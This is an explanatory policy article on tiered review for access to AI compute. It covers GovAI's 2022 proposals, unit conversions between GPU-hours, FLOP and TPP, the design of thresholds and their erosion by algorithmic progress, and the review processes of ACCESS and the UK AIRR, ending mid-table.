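# Review Requirements for Access to Larger Amounts of AI Compute

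## The proposal to match review to the amount of compute

Compute gating means withholding computing power from an AI developer until the developer passes a review. Proponents usually pair it with tiered access, with stricter requirements for larger requests. Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford, proposed such a scheme in June 2022 for a public computing service the United States was then planning. Governments and computing centres now run several related checks. Most assess a project's scientific merit or the threat a customer poses to national security, and few assess the safety of the AI system that would be built with the computing power.

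### What compute is and how developers get it

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) used the first meaning, defining compute as systems that combine processors, memory, data storage and networks at a scale beyond everyday computers. Applicants ask for hardware or time on it, while people worried about the resulting AI model care mainly about the amount of calculation, which is measured in different units.

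Public facilities mostly allocate compute in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many calculations at once, which suits it to AI, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The UK government's review describes a 2020 quantum-chemistry project that used 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer, equal to running a thousand GPUs for about five weeks. No public facility in Britain could have supplied that much.

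The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures speed.) An exascale supercomputer performs at least 10^18 operations per second, so a full day at that rate comes to about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP depends on the chip. A newer GPU performs more operations per hour, so the same allocation of GPU-hours allows a larger training run, the computation that produces a model. Running a finished model takes compute too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that running models already used most AI compute, even though one training run takes far more than one answer to a user.

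A developer can own its compute, rent it or receive it from the state. Meta, Google and Amazon are large enough to own theirs. Most others rent from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China, according to Sastry and colleagues. Academics rely on public compute. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) identifies several forms of it: general-purpose supercomputers, centres built for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and vouchers for commercial clouds. The public share is small. At the time of the UK review, British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs through public facilities, whereas Meta alone used 21,400 in 2022.

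Compute is the easiest input to an AI system to withhold. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Access is excludable because the holder of a physical chip can prevent others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on. Compute is quantifiable by the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Supply is concentrated because a handful of firms dominate key steps in designing and making the chips.

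Scarcity gives providers even more leverage, because they can turn one applicant away and serve the next. In 2023 the directors of most British public facilities described their systems as full or oversubscribed. One facility, DiRAC, had 120% oversubscription, and another had allocated all its capacity six months ahead. A company with its own data centre, however, does not have to apply to a provider.

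### The June 2022 submission

The American plan dates to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed the National Science Foundation to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022) describes the NAIRR as shared infrastructure that would give researchers and students computing power, data, educational tools and support.

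Researchers at Stanford had already suggested asking more of heavier users. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) recommended a base level of compute that would satisfy most researchers and a streamlined grant process for those with exceptional needs, to keep down the cost of processing awards. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource*, Jennifer King, one of the lead authors, also described a requirement that anyone applying for more than the base level of compute or data write an ethics impact statement. She said one of the main worries about this was that government would be reviewing the ethics of research while standards in AI ethics were still vague.

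Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, two GovAI researchers, went much further in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), their response to the task force's interim report. Three of their four recommendations concerned access to large models that others had trained, through an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a model on its host's computers without holding a copy. The fourth was tiered access to compute. They based the tiers on the interim report's protections for private and sensitive data, which they approved of, but they thought the task force had paid too little attention to the risks of the AI systems that researchers would build.

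Users of small amounts of compute would face minimal requirements or none. They might have to describe how they planned to use it and sign an agreement to follow a NAIRR code of conduct. The NAIRR would also make spot checks to see whether users were using the compute as they had described.

The proposal listed more options for large projects. The NAIRR could require developers to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing, and to go through an extended review, with policies on how they would publish and use the finished model. It could require an external audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to find risks. It could also give a few dozen researchers early access to a model and pay bounties for finding bias or safety flaws. Developers could reduce the risks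 by working on the model's accuracy, fairness, robustness, alignment and interpretability while building it. They could release the most general and capable models through an API, with monitoring and filters against misuse.

Nearly all of this is phrased as what could be done. Heim and Anderljung described no middle tier, set no threshold (the amount of compute at which a further requirement begins) and named no reviewer beyond the NAIRR itself. They also didn't specify the order of the steps. Auditors and red teams can't test the full model until the developer has received and used compute to train it. Unless the provider hands over the allocation in parts, only the review of the application and the promises about publication can come before the developer gets the compute, and the tests can only be a condition for releasing the model.

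The scheme's reach was also modest. Heim and Anderljung noted that private laboratories had produced every system to set a new compute record since 2016. Review at the NAIRR, an academic resource, would therefore have applied to the developers least likely to build the largest models. They hoped that the NAIRR would help write guidelines for responsible AI, enforce them on its own users, and so set a standard for the field.

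### Compute as a proxy for impact

The case for sorting projects by compute has two steps. First, Heim and Anderljung argued that compute predicts performance. They cited research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, and pointed out that leading systems in different fields, such as the language model PaLM and the protein-structure model AlphaFold, had all used a great deal of compute. Training PaLM took thousands of chips more than 64 days and would have cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million at cloud prices. Performance also depends on data, but there was no agreed measure of data quality that a rule could use.

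The second step links performance to potential impact, good and bad. A more capable system has more uses, so it matters more that its developers build and deploy it responsibly. A large training run is not evidence that a model is dangerous or that its developers mean harm, but it is a reason to look more closely at the project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Heim later co-wrote, calls training compute a high-level proxy for capabilities and lists dangerous specialised models that need little compute among the limits of the approach.

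Heim and Anderljung did not think it sufficient to sort projects by purpose instead, though they would have kept this as a supplement, with stricter requirements in fields such as health care and biometric identification. A system built for one use can often serve another. Their example was a drug-discovery system, which they described more fully in a British submission that August. The scientists who owned the system had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it found several with a predicted toxicity above that of publicly known chemical warfare agents. The models that take the most compute also tend to be general-purpose, and even their developers struggle to predict what they will be able to do. A reviewer may therefore learn very little about the risk from an applicant's honest statement of purpose.

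The toxin story is a stronger argument against relying on intended use than for relying on compute. The danger didn't depend on the size of the system, and a threshold set for large language models could let such a tool escape review. Heim and Anderljung partly addressed this problem. They wanted thresholds to differ by field or type of system, since the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models. They suggested starting with some fraction of the FLOP used in the final training run of state-of-the-art systems. Developers commonly publish that FLOP figure, but it excludes the rest of the development process, so they treated it as a lower bound on the compute needed to build such a system.

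### The idea in the United Kingdom

On 5 August 2022 the same two researchers took the proposal to the UK's Future of Compute Review, an independent panel studying the country's computing needs. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, said that if the panel recommended a public compute fund, the fund should have tiers. They called compute a "finite, rivalrous resource", meaning that an hour one user spends on a chip is unavailable to anyone else. Government would have to choose between applicants in any case, and they thought it should weigh responsible practice alongside scientific merit and practicability. Beyond public computing, they expected regulatory burdens to grow with the capabilities of AI systems over the coming decades, and training compute to become a particularly important factor in setting those burdens.

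Another submission to the panel, *Future of compute review* by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), started from that wider ambition. Its authors worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the University of Cambridge and the AI company Anthropic. They asked for more compute for academics and, separately, for government to monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development generally. For the second task, they outlined a "tiered" approach based on the amount of compute. They argued that compute is fairly easy to quantify and that its supply and use are highly centralised.

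The panel reported in March 2023. It recommended an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 new top-specification AI chips, open to any UK AI researcher for small experiments and, through frequent calls for applications, to more ambitious projects. The panel had thus proposed the compute fund that the GovAI proposal depended on, and a split between small and large requests. In its one paragraph on safety, the panel wrote that, because AI research was increasingly dual-use, the government "may wish to consider" how such research undergoes ethics and safety oversight, and that it could support work on technical means of monitoring compute use. The review did not include either suggestion in its list of required actions.

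*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, signed by Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung, Girish Sastry of OpenAI and others, called the review's result a missed opportunity because the panel had acknowledged novel risks but made no practical recommendation to address them. This criticism is fair to the review's list of actions but slightly harsh on its paragraph about those risks, which did suggest research on monitoring. GovAI's page for the response describes it as the view of its authors only.

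The signatories then suggested four measures of their own. First, the new AI Research Resource would have tiers, and users who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside scrutiny. Second, AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold to the authorities, perhaps through a voluntary pilot at first, and might one day need a licence before starting them. Third, compute providers would carry out know-your-customer checks on very large users, much as banks do, to establish who they are and whether the compute might aid human rights abuses. Fourth, academics would get API access to the leading commercial models.

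With reporting and customer checks, the proposal extended beyond public computing to companies that own their data centres and companies that rent out compute. The signatories defended this by arguing that it would affect only a handful of customers and only the largest general-purpose models.

Public bodies moved more slowly. The NAIRR task force's final report did call for the NAIRR's operator to publish ethics review criteria and draw on the NIST framework that Heim and Anderljung had named, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). But two years later, Davies and Vipra were still recommending that governments explore conditions on the use of public compute, which "could" incorporate safety testing.

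### Three purposes of review

A provider may review a large request to ration a scarce resource, to keep compute from hostile users, or to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Later schemes mix these purposes, and the same request can be treated quite differently depending on the purpose of the review. In a hypothetical case, a respected university laboratory asks for a million GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins.

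A reviewer who is rationing compute compares the laboratory with other applicants, usually through merit review, which assesses a project's scientific value, methods and need for the resources. ACCESS (2026), a US programme that allocates time on research computers, requires a ten-page proposal and a panel review for its largest projects but approves most requests in under 24 hours. Large requests get more scrutiny because large awards displace more of other people's work and because reviews take a lot of staff time. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) cites British operators who described allocation reviews that take 60 to 100 person-hours, and it recommends a lighter process for small requests. Rationing would not be a reason for review on a machine with spare capacity.

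If the aim is to keep compute from hostile users, the reviewer wants to know who is behind the laboratory and who will really use the chips. The US export controls of October 2022, which barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, serve this purpose. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues more generally that limits on compute can stop malicious actors from building or modifying large models, and that the risks and benefits should therefore be analysed before a lot of it is provided. The university would probably pass this review easily, whatever its model could do.

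A review meant to prevent dangerous development examines the model itself. Reviewers would ask whether the model could design toxins as well as medicines, how the laboratory would find out, and how it would stop others from using the model that way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) states the assumption that links this purpose to large amounts of compute: the most capable models pose the worst risks, and their performance depends on the compute used to train them. A team with excellent science and a verified identity could still fail such a review, and the review would still be needed if chips were plentiful.

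Heim and Anderljung tied the third purpose to the first, reasoning that the NAIRR had to choose among applicants anyway, so it might as well favour those who took care. This is practical because the application form and the committee already exist. But a committee that ranks applicants has no fixed standard, so a dangerous project can win compute when few apply, and a harmless one can lose it when many do. A review meant to prevent dangerous development needs a requirement that a project meets or fails regardless of who else has applied.

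## Choosing the amount of compute that triggers review

Heim and Anderljung did not set the numbers in their proposal. A provider using their scheme would have to choose them, and would first have to pick a unit. It could measure the amount of calculation in a training run (in FLOP), the time a project spends on chips (in GPU-hours), or the computing capacity a user holds at any one moment, for which US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A project can be over the limit in one unit and well under it in another.

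### Converting between the units

One formula connects them:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The peak is the highest speed at which the manufacturer rates a chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI paper on using compute in regulation, calculate that one Nvidia A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Their figure leaves out utilisation, so a real training run would manage less.

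A hypothetical provider offers H100s, a newer Nvidia chip that peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, each GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The table shows how three requests compare with 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

| Hypothetical request | Calculation | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
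|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.14% |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% |
| 7 million GPU-hours | 10^25 FLOP | 100% |

The middle request would be very large for an academic project, but it is only a fifth of the EU figure. It is well above the 850,000 GPU-hours of the German quantum-chemistry project, and it would cost about $2.5 million at $1.80 an hour, the H100 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed and called optimistic.

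The result depends on the chip and its utilisation. At 30% utilisation the 1.4 million GPU-hours yield 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50% they yield 2.5 × 10^24. On A100s at 40% they yield only 6 × 10^23. A provider that set its threshold in GPU-hours would therefore have to revise it for each generation of chips. But it could apply the threshold as soon as an application arrived, because applicants request compute in GPU-hours and providers meter it that way.

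A threshold in FLOP applies to the training run itself and stays the same when the chips change, but the provider has to rely on the applicant's estimate of the run's FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate this before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and that they have good commercial reasons to get it right. The provider can also calculate a ceiling from the GPU-hours requested, without relying on the applicant's estimate. Even at 100% utilisation, 1.4 million GPU-hours on H100s yield 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision, so this request alone could not reach 10^25. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed and would bring the ceiling almost exactly to the threshold.

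TPP accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers keeps the same score. An H100 scores about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips a user controls. One US rule uses an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take roughly 390 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. They would supply the 1.4 million GPU-hours in eleven weeks.

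A capacity threshold doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A user who borrows 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds 12 million TPP but does only a tiny fraction of the work of a large training run. Keeping 700 of them for fourteen months stays below 12 million TPP, yet passes 10^25 FLOP. However, a provider can check capacity before any software runs, and the threshold covers the use of finished models as well as training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for hard limits on AI development, proposes stricter verification for any cluster with fast internal connections that can perform 10^18 FLOP per second, which is about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. The condition about connections makes sense because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results.

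A public computing centre would probably find it most practical to keep GPU-hours on the application form and convert them to FLOP using a published figure for each chip. Capacity could be a second trigger for users who hold many chips at once.

### What counts towards the total

A developer who needs 7 million GPU-hours could try to stay below the threshold by submitting five requests for 1.4 million each. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, mentions a proposal to monitor use below the threshold to catch both this kind of splitting and outsourcing. Reviewers would therefore need to add up all the requests that contribute to one model, however far apart they are submitted. They would also need to treat companies under common ownership as one applicant, and perhaps unrelated partners who pass a partly trained model between them.

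Compute is harder to count when training is split between sites. A laboratory could train for two months at one supercomputing centre, then copy the model to another and continue there. Neither centre would know the total unless the laboratory declared it or the centres shared records. The distance between the sites makes no difference to a threshold in FLOP, but it matters for a capacity threshold because distant clusters may not have fast enough connections to work on one model at the same time.

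People also disagree about which stages of development to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a broad body of data, and leave out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model afterwards. They gave three reasons: scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that nobody could keep measuring it. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. The EU AI Act instead counts the cumulative compute used to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned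 it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The case for ignoring later stages has weakened since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two uses of compute that have grown in importance relative to pre-training: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and the compute used while a finished model works on an answer. A compute provider has another reason to include reinforcement learning, because it can't easily tell which stage of training its chips will be used for. The objection about endless remeasurement also matters less here, because the provider already records every allocation.

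Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. Developers typically report only the small model's compute. Aguirre would add the larger model's, since he counts every computation that could have changed the result. This closes a loophole, but it would be a poor rule for a public computing centre. If the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a student who used some of its output in a 10,000-GPU-hour project would cross any threshold now in use. The centre could instead ask applicants to name the larger model, and it could add only the compute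 used to generate the data.

Counting failed runs, by contrast, can make the total too high. Aguirre excludes trial models that people examined and discarded, which is reasonable after the fact because those runs did not contribute to the final model. But an access review happens before training, when nobody knows which runs will fail. The simplest rule would count the whole allocation as if it all went into one successful model. This overstates the compute in most finished models, so a provider using this rule should set a somewhat higher threshold.

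Inference, or running a finished model, needs separate treatment from training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it surveyed counted training compute and that none imposed duties based on inference. But extra compute during inference can improve a model's answers, for example by letting it attempt a problem many times and choose the best result, so a developer can train a smaller model and make up some of the difference with extra inference. Adding inference to the training total, however, would trigger review for a hospital that ran a modest model for years. Aguirre's separate limit on the rate of inference, 10^20 FLOP per second, avoids this problem, though a limit that high would affect only the very largest users.

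### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of performance with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better data accounts for part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is an almost threefold reduction each year. Two estimates from December 2025 suggest a faster decline.

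Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, then needed to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a yearly fall in the compute needed of about six times.

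Ho and colleagues give a very wide range, from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because k is estimated from three families of four models each. One family implies a fourfold fall each year and another implies a twentyfold fall. Their central estimate rose to nine when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates only how fast the least compute needed to match a given capability falls once somebody has reached it. The author grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined index and, at each level, drew a line through the record lows in compute. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence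 in each line gave a factor of about 60. The author's overall guess for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that the results varied too widely to be reliable. For one level of capability, they implied that the compute needed to reach it fell 30,000-fold per year. The commenter also suspected that the result was driven by two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average rate dropped from about 60-fold to 44-fold per year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the commenter forecast that the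 compute needed for one level of capability would fall about 13-fold in a year.

MIRI's question is more relevant to setting a review threshold. A provider that sets a threshold because of a dangerous capability wants to know how soon a later developer could reach that capability with a smaller request. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that now takes g times the threshold will fall below it after log g / log r years. For g = 10, this takes about two years at r = 3, fifteen months at r = 6 and nine months at r = 20.

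The next table applies the same formula to the earlier hypothetical requests. It shows when each request would provide enough compute to reach a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1.4 million GPU-hours suffice after | 10,000 GPU-hours suffice after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (older estimate) | 18 months | 6 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 11 months | 3.7 years |
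| 20 times (MIRI, overall guess) | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times (MIRI, weighted average) | 5 months | 1.6 years |

These times assume the same chips throughout. Faster chips would shorten them.

The last column is less reliable, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past algorithmic progress as heavily biased towards large scales. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours may therefore gain less each year than the table implies. The Epoch AI essay's own estimate, based on a review of published ones, is that the compute needed falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from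 2 to 50.

A fixed threshold can still be useful after small developers start to fall below it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that the heaviest users of compute tend to discover new capabilities first and others catch up later. Distillation strengthens this pattern because a larger model has to exist before a smaller one can be trained from it. Reviewers would therefore usually first see a dangerous capability in a project large enough to face review, and the months in the table are roughly how much warning they would have before smaller projects could reproduce it.

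### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds written into rules were likely to fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Algorithmic progress, fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a larger one and using more compute for inference can each increase what a model can do with little or no increase in the compute that most thresholds count.

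Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They break the path from compute to risk, which Heim and Anderljung had also traced, into three imperfect correlations: compute with accuracy in prediction, accuracy with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They accept that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that a threshold should be used only to select models for a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what their developers must do. They compare this to the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

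They also argue that the alternatives are harder to use as a first filter. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they come after training, and their results vary with the tester's methods. The number of users is unknown until release. Compute is the only measure that both sides can estimate in advance and a provider can check afterwards. This is a strong argument for using compute when the review must happen before training.

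Some recent evidence also suggests that compute predicts the best performance a model can reach. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the top of the range of scores at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted the curve to earlier generations of models and checked it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2% of what they expected. In mathematical reasoning, the top scores at a given level of compute kept rising.

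This evidence suits a filter because a reviewer needs to know how capable a model of a given size could be. It is somewhat at odds with the estimate that the compute needed falls sixfold every year, which would imply rising ceilings nearly everywhere. The studies used different benchmarks, and progress may be uneven. If progress is uneven, a threshold could stay useful for some capabilities long after it had failed for others.

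Heim and Koessler's reply best answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A harmless project above the threshold loses some time and money before a closer review clears it. The reply is a much weaker answer for dangerous projects below the threshold, because nobody reviews them. Heim and Koessler leave some of these projects to other laws and suggest updating the threshold for the rest. Whether a compute gate can work therefore depends a good deal on how its threshold is updated.

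### Fixed, moving and combined thresholds

A fixed number is easy to plan around because a developer can tell months ahead whether it applies. But by the estimates above, it goes out of date as a guide to any particular capability within a year or two.

The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold, and the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when reviews were due at set intervals. But annual reviews would be slow here. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it halves in under five months. A provider that revised its threshold once a year would then have to set it at a sixth of the level it would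 otherwise choose, so that it lasted until the next review.

Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if models just above it proved harmless, or if cheaper computing brought so many small developers into scope that review became unmanageable. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the danger that regulators will keep lowering the threshold until the relevant training runs fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. In the extreme case, a single consumer chip would be enough for such a run, and control through compute would probably stop working altogether.

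Heim and Anderljung suggest setting the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in state-of-the-art systems, so that it moves with the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing about fivefold a year. A threshold at a tenth of the frontier would then start at about 10^25 FLOP and rise to 5 × 10^25 a year later. Over the same year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about sixfold, or about thirtyfold relative to the threshold. A capability that initially needed ten times the threshold would fall below it in about eight months, compared with fifteen if the threshold were fixed. A moving threshold is good for watching the most advanced models and keeps the number of reviews manageable. It is bad for tracking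 a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, because the danger doesn't shrink when other models become more advanced.

A rule could also define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, the threshold might be 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. This would suit a known danger better, but it requires an agreed rate of progress, and there isn't one. After two years, the adjustment would be a factor of 9 if efficiency grew threefold each year and 400 if it grew twentyfold, so an applicant with a stake in the result could easily dispute the rate.

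Thresholds can also differ by field. The 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The university laboratory's request for a million GPU-hours for a protein-design model comes to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, which is fourteen times the biological threshold but only a seventh of the EU figure. About 70,000 GPU-hours would have triggered review under the biological threshold. Using that threshold for every field would create a lot of review work, since more than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. The article also warns that officials may find it hard to verify how much biological data went into a model, or to classify one trained on a mixture. Some fields may also need too little compute for any threshold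 to be practical.

Combined triggers add a second measure to compensate for the weaknesses of compute. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. SB 1047 would have required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, so cheaper projects would have stayed exempt as prices fell. Aguirre's scheme sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need approval of its safety plan. The scheme would also prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifted the cap.

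A provider reviewing a request for compute can't use a capability trigger in quite this way, because the review comes too early. It could instead test the applicant's previous model, or the existing model that the project would build on, and lower the threshold if the results were worrying. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Even a 5-fold gain would bring the 1.4-million-GPU-hour project level with a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. To catch such models, a provider would need to start its review at 2 × 10^24 FLOP or below.

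## Public computing programmes that ask more of larger requests

Some public computing programmes already use thresholds, set in credits or GPU-hours instead of FLOP. An applicant who wants more compute has to write a longer proposal, satisfy more reviewers or wait for a fixed deadline. Examples are ACCESS, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which the UK government set up after the Future of Compute Review recommended it. In both programmes, most of the extra scrutiny concerns research quality and efficient use of the machines.

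### ACCESS: from an abstract to a committee

ACCESS gives most researchers credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. Applicants can start at any of its four levels.

| Level | Ceiling | Main document | Committee review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | Abstract | None |
| Discover | 1.5 million credits | One-page description | None |
| Accelerate | 3 million credits | Description of three to five pages | Some members |
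| Maximize | No general ceiling | Ten-page proposal, plus performance data | Full panel |

Explore is for small jobs such as trying out a machine, teaching a class or writing a thesis. Discover applicants also describe the project's objectives and the kind of machine it needs. For Accelerate, ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* calls for an estimate of the GPU-hours, broken down by computation, and a description of the methods and the team's readiness to carry them out. It limits the description to three pages, although the general policy allows five. ACCESS takes requests for these three levels all year and usually decides within two weeks.

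A committee of volunteer experts from universities, laboratories and companies meets twice a year to review Maximize requests. ACCESS assigns each proposal to members who know the field and looks for outside reviewers if none do. The full committee then discusses the proposal and recommends an amount, which may be only as large as an Accelerate or Discover award. Members can't review requests from their own institution, their former students or their recent collaborators. An applicant who thinks the committee cut the award unfairly has four weeks to appeal.

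Applicants can lose more time to the timetable than to the paperwork. The summer 2026 window closed on 31 July, the panel was due to meet on 31 August, and awards were to begin on 1 October. A team that finished its proposal on 1 August would have to wait for the next window, which opens in December, and could not start until 1 April 2027, eight months after the proposal was ready.

The committee mainly reviews the proposed computing. Reviewers ask whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned experiments are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project would use the right machine efficiently. Applicants have up to five pages to show how fast their code runs, ideally with tests on the machine they want. The committee can reject a proposal that leaves out this evidence or doesn't describe what other computing the team can use. If the project has a grant that already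 went through merit review, the committee doesn't judge the science again and checks only that the request fits the grant.

ACCESS panel members judge a project's merit without considering how much computing time is available. If they recommend more time than the machines can supply, ACCESS staff and the machines' operators reduce the awards using a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to NSF-funded projects.

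Below the Maximize level, ACCESS initially releases no more than half of each level's credit ceiling, so an Accelerate project can start with up to 1.5 million credits. To get the rest, the project's leader submits a progress report of up to three pages on the work so far, how the computing supported it, any publications in progress and the plan for finishing. The report is a routine check that also applies to a student's Explore project.

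When researchers exchange their credits, the machine's operator makes a further decision. It can approve, change or decline the exchange, depending on whether the work suits the machine and whether there is room. This is a useful point for a compute gate because the operator knows which hardware the project will use and the project hasn't yet begun computing on it.

ACCESS also has rules that make it harder to split a large request into small ones. A researcher can generally have only one project for each merit-reviewed grant, cannot move credits between projects, and must apply for Maximize to exceed the Accelerate ceiling for a single grant. But these rules apply to each grant separately, so a laboratory with four grants could have four projects, and no rule requires anyone to add up the compute used for one model.

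Identity checks, by contrast, are the same for requests of every size, from a student's Explore award to a team's Maximize award. Every user needs an email address from a recognised organisation and must not appear on any of several US restriction lists, including the Entity List used in export controls. ACCESS tightened these rules after an NSF notice on research security in July 2025.

### The UK routes, from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours

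UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, handles applications to the AIRR. The programme's largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Applicants choose between several routes, which offer different amounts of compute and have different rules.

| Route | GPU-hours | Reviewers | Published timing | Ethics among the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
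| Gateway | 10,000 | One staff member | About one month to access | No |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | One staff member | Two weeks at most | No |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | Fellow applicants | Four weeks for reviews alone | Yes |
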